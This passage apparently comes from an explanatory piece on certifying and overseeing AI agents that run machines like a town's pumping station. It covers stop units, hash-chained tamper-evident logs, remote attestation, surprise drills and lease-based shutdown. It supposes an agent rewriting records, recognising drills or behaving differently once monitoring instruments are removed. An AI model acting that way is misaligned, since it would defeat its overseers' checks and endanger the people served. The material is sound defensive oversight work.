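The 99.9% figure therefore rests more on accumulated experience than on direct measurement. This is reasonable for receivers, batteries and explosive charges because engineers know how they usually fail. Engineers have no comparable experience with AI agents, so a certifier could apply this approach to an agent's stop unit but not to the agent itself.

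Flight termination also has a simple outcome. The vehicle must come down without endangering a protected area, and its condition afterwards doesn't matter. But a certifier of pumping stations would have to test the whole shutdown, including the order in which the valves close and what happens to the town's water.

Full certification would be excessive for many machines. The US aviation regulator's guidance for commercial launches (Federal Register, 2025) bases the reliability required of a flight safety system on how many casualties to expect if the vehicle fails. On the same principle, a crop sprayer and a pump that protects a village could have different requirements. But this first version of the guidance covers only single-use systems and doesn't address their software, which is the hardest part to assess in a machine that runs for years and receives updates.

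### Checks after release

A machine can change after passing every test if its parts wear out, someone installs an update, or an intruder alters its software. Its owner can keep checking it by reading its logs, inspecting its software and running occasional drills.

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. The usual method uses a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if any part of the data does. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the one before. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An intruder who controls the computer could recalculate every later entry, so the owner also needs a copy of the latest hash that the intruder can't reach. The hash is only 32 bytes long, so the pumping station could send it with each daily report. The owner could then use it to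 detect changes to any entry already in the log.

Between contacts, the agent or an intruder could still rewrite anything the station has recorded since the last report. A separate recorder that can only add entries prevents this, and a counter that can't go backwards reveals missing entries. Neither helps if an entry was false when it was recorded, for example because a broken sensor showed an open valve as closed.

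The owner can also ask for proof of which software is running, which is called remote attestation. As the machine starts, a security chip hashes each program before it runs. The owner later sends a random number, and the chip signs it along with the hashes. The owner then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. As with Petrie's chip licences, the random number prevents an old response from being replayed.

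A machine that keeps radio silence can't take part in this exchange, but its stop unit can compare the hashes locally and prevent the machine from starting if one is wrong. Either way, the check identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the notes it has stored during weeks of work. If the hashes leave these out, two agents with identical proofs could behave quite differently.

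Drills check the complete machine, including parts that have seized since the last test. Suppose a shut-off valve seizes about once every ten years and nobody notices until someone tries to close it. The valve will be stuck about 5% of the time with yearly drills, but only 0.4% with monthly ones. Each drill stops the machine unnecessarily, but operators can move a valve a tenth of the way to show that it isn't stuck, and save complete shutdowns for days when the storage tank is full.

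Some drills should come without warning. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down some of Netflix's own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that survive such failures. The operator of a pumping station could skip a renewal now and then without telling the agent. An agent that can't tell a drill from a real outage has a reason to behave well in both. But it may learn to recognise drills if they always fall on a Tuesday, or if a technician always arrives the day before. The operator should warn the town's emergency services through a channel that the agent can't read.

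Updates can invalidate earlier test results, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. If every new version of the agent required another 299 tests of three days each, the owner would stop either updating or testing. Keeping the stop unit separate also helps here, because an update to the agent doesn't change the stop unit's code. The evidence about that code still holds, so testers need to repeat only the tests that involve both the agent and the stop unit. A change to the stop unit should lead to a full new round of tests and a new proof.

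| Behaviour | Test | Evidence it can give | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Send genuine, forged, replayed and weak orders at random moments | Error rates for the receiver, down to one in 10,000 within minutes | A new kind of forgery, or a stolen key |
| Signalling | Compare reports with instruments the machine can't influence | How often reports match events, including staged faults | The machine may report differently once the instruments are gone |
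| Default behaviour | Cut the real link without warning and time the response | The longest stop delay seen, and a proof that the logic follows its rules | Situations that nobody tested, worn parts, or a badly chosen rule |
| Stopping when the lease ends | Withhold renewals, both with a shortened lease and at full length | A bound on the stop delay that doesn't depend on the agent | A faulty clock, or harm the agent does before the lease ends |
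| Behaving the same after release | Check logs and software hashes, hold drills, and retest after updates | Signs of tampering, seized parts and unapproved software | An agent that recognises drills, or whose stored notes have changed it |
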